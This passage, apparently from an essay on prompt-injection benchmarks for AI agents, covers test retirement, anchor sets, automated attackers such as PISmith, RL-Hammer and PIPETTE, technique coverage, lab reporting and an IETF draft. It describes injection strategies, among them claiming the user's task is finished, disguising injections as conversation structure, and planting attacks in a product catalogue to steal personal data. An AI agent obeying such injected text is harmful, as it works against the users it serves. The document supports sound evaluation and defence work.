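7. Retire items by a rule written in advance. For example, an attack could leave the scored set after failing 20 times against each of five current models from different developers. If those 100 failures were independent, the attack's average success rate would almost certainly be below 3%. It would then move to the regression test. A developer who decides case by case when to drop a test could drop one just because its new model did badly.

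8. Link each version to the previous one with an anchor set, a small group of items that stays the same in both.

Suppose two versions of a benchmark share 100 anchor attacks. Last year's model had an ASR of 30% on version 1 and 24% on the anchor. This year's model has an ASR of 30% on version 2 but only 12% on the anchor. The overall ASR is the same, but half as many anchor attacks succeeded against the new model, so the new items in version 2 are probably harder. With 100 anchor attacks, this gap is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, so a much smaller anchor would be of little use.

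An anchor also ages as developers learn its attacks, and keeping it private only slows this down. A second way to link two versions is to run the same old model on both. The model should have downloadable weights, since companies change or withdraw the models they host. If it scores 35% on version 1 and 50% on version 2, version 2 is harder for that model. The Arena's transfer results suggest that version 2 may not be harder for every model, so several reference models are better than one.

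With dated attacks and several stored models, testers could fill in much of the table *a*(*i*, *j*), which pairs each year's attacks with each year's systems. Running new attacks on old models is the retrospective test that antivirus laboratories used. Running old attacks on new models as well would help show how much of a change came from attackers and how much from defenders.

### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

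A refresh can add thousands of attacks but very little variety. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the research that Zorz reported in November 2026, examines whether a tool that finds more attacks also produces better training data.

He and colleagues ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the 560 cases in AgentDyn. Both tools train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for success. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of cases and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the agent on each collection of injections, either by reinforcement learning (rewarding good runs) or by supervised fine-tuning (copying good runs). They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attack methods not used in training. The table gives the success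 rate of whichever method did best.

| Agent and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |

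The tool that found more attacks gave the weaker defence in three of four settings. Only the first row shows a large difference, and even that could be chance. The differences in the other three are only one or two cases. On Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows are a poor test of whether more attacks help. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a bigger collection is better, but only weak evidence that it is worse.

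He and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the lack of benefit. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such a feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

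To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, and a model graded, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained attacks from an unseen collection. If a tool keeps finding new strategies, this explainability score should keep rising. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, it levelled off near 0.20. For PISmith, it stagnated or fell after the first two of nine rounds.

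Their own tool, PIPETTE, uses the same score as part of its reward:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is scored 1 or 0, so an attack earns this reward only if it works and the known strategies don't explain it. PIPETTE's attacks eventually explained the unseen collection much better, with a score of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, partly because the tool was rewarded for something close to what the test measures. Agents trained with the whole system provide better evidence. When attackers rewrote their injections about 250 times, they succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on three models. But PIPETTE also trains the agent in a new way, so not all of that improvement comes from more varied attacks.

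Similar results come from other systems. The RETA team found that adding attacks based on two templates made an agent more vulnerable to a third kind. *AutoPI* cites a test of a system called ASPIRE, in which a search that kept refining what worked had an attack success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that kept exploring had a rate of 40.0% but found 81.

*AutoPI* measures variety using a published taxonomy of 34 injection techniques in six classes. Coverage is the share of techniques with at least one successful attack. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the *AutoPI* attacker covered more than 90% of the techniques, while the attackers it was compared with each covered at most 65%. The taxonomy's creators report that the usual agent benchmarks contain only two to four of the six classes.

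Missing classes bias a robustness score in one direction. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attacker limited to class *c*. A test that covers only some classes finds the lowest R among those, and

lowest R among tested classes ≥ lowest R among all classes

so the test can make the agent look safer than it is, but never less safe. In one example that *AutoPI* cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It withstood only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, disguising the injection as part of the conversation's structure. The general attacker was free to use that technique too, but hadn't exploited it fully.

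Coverage counts a technique after one success, however rare, and ignores any technique missing from the taxonomy. Real injections also tend to combine techniques, while *AutoPI* tries one at a time. Maintainers can still use the idea by reporting the attack success rate for each technique and limiting how many attacks each one contributes. The Arena set instead allows at most nine attacks per model and scenario, which spreads attacks across scenarios but lets the same technique appear in all of them.

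### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's reporting has changed a good deal since the Claude Opus 4.5 system card of November 2025. According to TechFeed, the benchmark that replaced ART is joint work with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, and covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

Anthropic now follows several steps of the protocol. It dates the set, states the number of attempts, warns readers about models that had been targets, and adds adaptive attackers and live competitions. Anthropic also warns, in a passage that *AutoPI* quotes, that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The link between the old and new benchmarks is weaker. Opus 4.8 was tested on both, so its single-attempt scores could connect them, but the larger attempt budgets differ (10 and 100 for ART, 15 for the new set).

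OpenAI has put more emphasis on automated attackers. *GPT-Red*, published on 15 July 2026, reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. *AutoPI* notes that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defender, and that OpenAI now requires its attacker to avoid this. Google rewards its attacker for new kinds of manipulation, but not for new wording.

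Automated attackers like these are probably the fastest way to keep attacks current. But outsiders can't run a company's private attacker, so they can't tell whether a low attack success rate comes from a strong model or a weak attacker. The shared benchmark is therefore still useful as a check, even when most scores on it are low.

### Platforms and a draft standard

Some researchers have built platforms that make attacks easier to replace. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe theirs, *DoomArena*, as a framework and "not a benchmark in itself". It wraps around an existing test environment and inserts attacks as the agent works. The tester specifies which component is hostile, which attack to use and what counts as success. The attack code is separate from the environment, so one attack can run in several environments, and adding a new threat model may take only a few lines of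 code.

In one airline customer-service test, Boisvert and colleagues moved the attack from the user to a product catalogue, and the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 39.1%. The attacker's goal also changed, from getting an unauthorised refund to stealing personal information, so the two rates don't measure the same risk. But a benchmark that tested only hostile users would have rated this agent as fairly safe.

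DTap is much larger, with more than 50 environments and 6,682 tasks, 3,876 of them attacks. Testers can reset each environment to a saved state and replay a run exactly. An automated attacker chooses from more than 200 strategies and can combine injections in several places. The attacks that Chen and colleagues released were tuned on a substitute agent, yet they succeeded against every agent tested, with rates of up to 55.7% for agents built with Google's development kit. These released attacks are now a static set, so the environments and the automated attacker are likely to stay useful for longer.

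*PIArena* provides a shared platform for comparing defences. Many of these defences had looked effective in their developers' tests but did worse on other data.

A standard could help by making everyone report the same things. In July 2026, Han, Chen and colleagues at China Mobile proposed one in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (2026), which they submitted to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. The document is an internet draft, a work in progress without the status of a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone updates it.

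The draft defines 55 metrics, from resistance to injections to the storage of logs. Each one is a pass rate:

metric value = passed test cases / total test cases

A case also counts as failed if the agent doesn't respond in time, so a slow agent could look insecure. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so an agent that withstands an attack once would pass just like one that withstands 200 versions of it.

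The draft by Han and colleagues allows only controllable, reproducible inputs and excludes untraceable data from outside networks. This makes results easier to repeat but rules out the kind of live test that antivirus laboratories adopted. The draft has sections on handling attack texts and on misuse of results, but none on updating or retiring test cases. If the working group takes it up, version dates, attempt budgets and a retirement rule would be useful additions.

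### Objections to a changing test

A test that keeps changing is harder to reproduce. Archiving every version solves this for the fixed part of the test, and replayable environments help with the rest. An adaptive attack won't run the same way twice, because both the attacker and the agent involve some randomness. Testers can save the full record of each run so that others can replay the injections and check the scoring. They can also repeat the whole attack several times to show how much the result varies. Developers should be able to dispute errors before publication, as antivirus vendors can under AMTSO's standard.

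The labor and money required are a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues spent more than 16,000 expert hours over 20 months, and $120,000 on access to models. That is about four hours and $31 per attack case, though the hours also covered work on the platform. Few academic groups could repeat an effort of this size every two months.

Most refreshes can be much smaller. A full run of AgentDojo cost about $35 for 629 cases in 2024, or about 5.6 cents a case. At that price, 250 attempts at each of 40 cases would cost about $560, plus the cost of running the attacker. The same number of attempts at all 629 cases would cost about $8,750. A team could therefore run an adaptive test on a small random sample at every major release and replace the full set only if the sample shows a problem. The attacker's computing time also varies by method. *AutoPI* reports 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor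 time per attempt for its own attacker, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three others once training is included.

The results of adaptive tests also depend on the attacker's skill. He et al. separate two meanings of "adaptive" that researchers often confuse: an attacker who knows how the defence works, and an attacker who keeps changing the injection after seeing the results. Researchers should state whether one or both apply to their test, and which model writes the attacks. The comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and a larger one might have done better.

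Attacking models will keep improving, so the success rate of adaptive attacks could rise even if an agent hasn't changed. To tell whether the attacker has improved or the agent has become weaker, testers can run the attacker from the previous version of the test alongside the new one, with the same budget. If the new attacker succeeds more often but the old one does no better than before, the attacker has improved and the agent hasn't become weaker.

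The last worry, that criminals will use published attacks, is reasonable because injection tools are already on sale, although Google's scans found little use of published techniques. But keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking it and small developers from training on it, and gives the companies with access an advantage.

Delayed release seems the best compromise. Maintainers can give new attacks to the affected developers immediately, describe them publicly by class and success rate, and publish the texts once the main products resist them. Some people will still be using older models by then, and the attacks may still work on those. For attacks that still work against widely used open models, which their developers can't update remotely, maintainers may have to wait longer or never publish the text.
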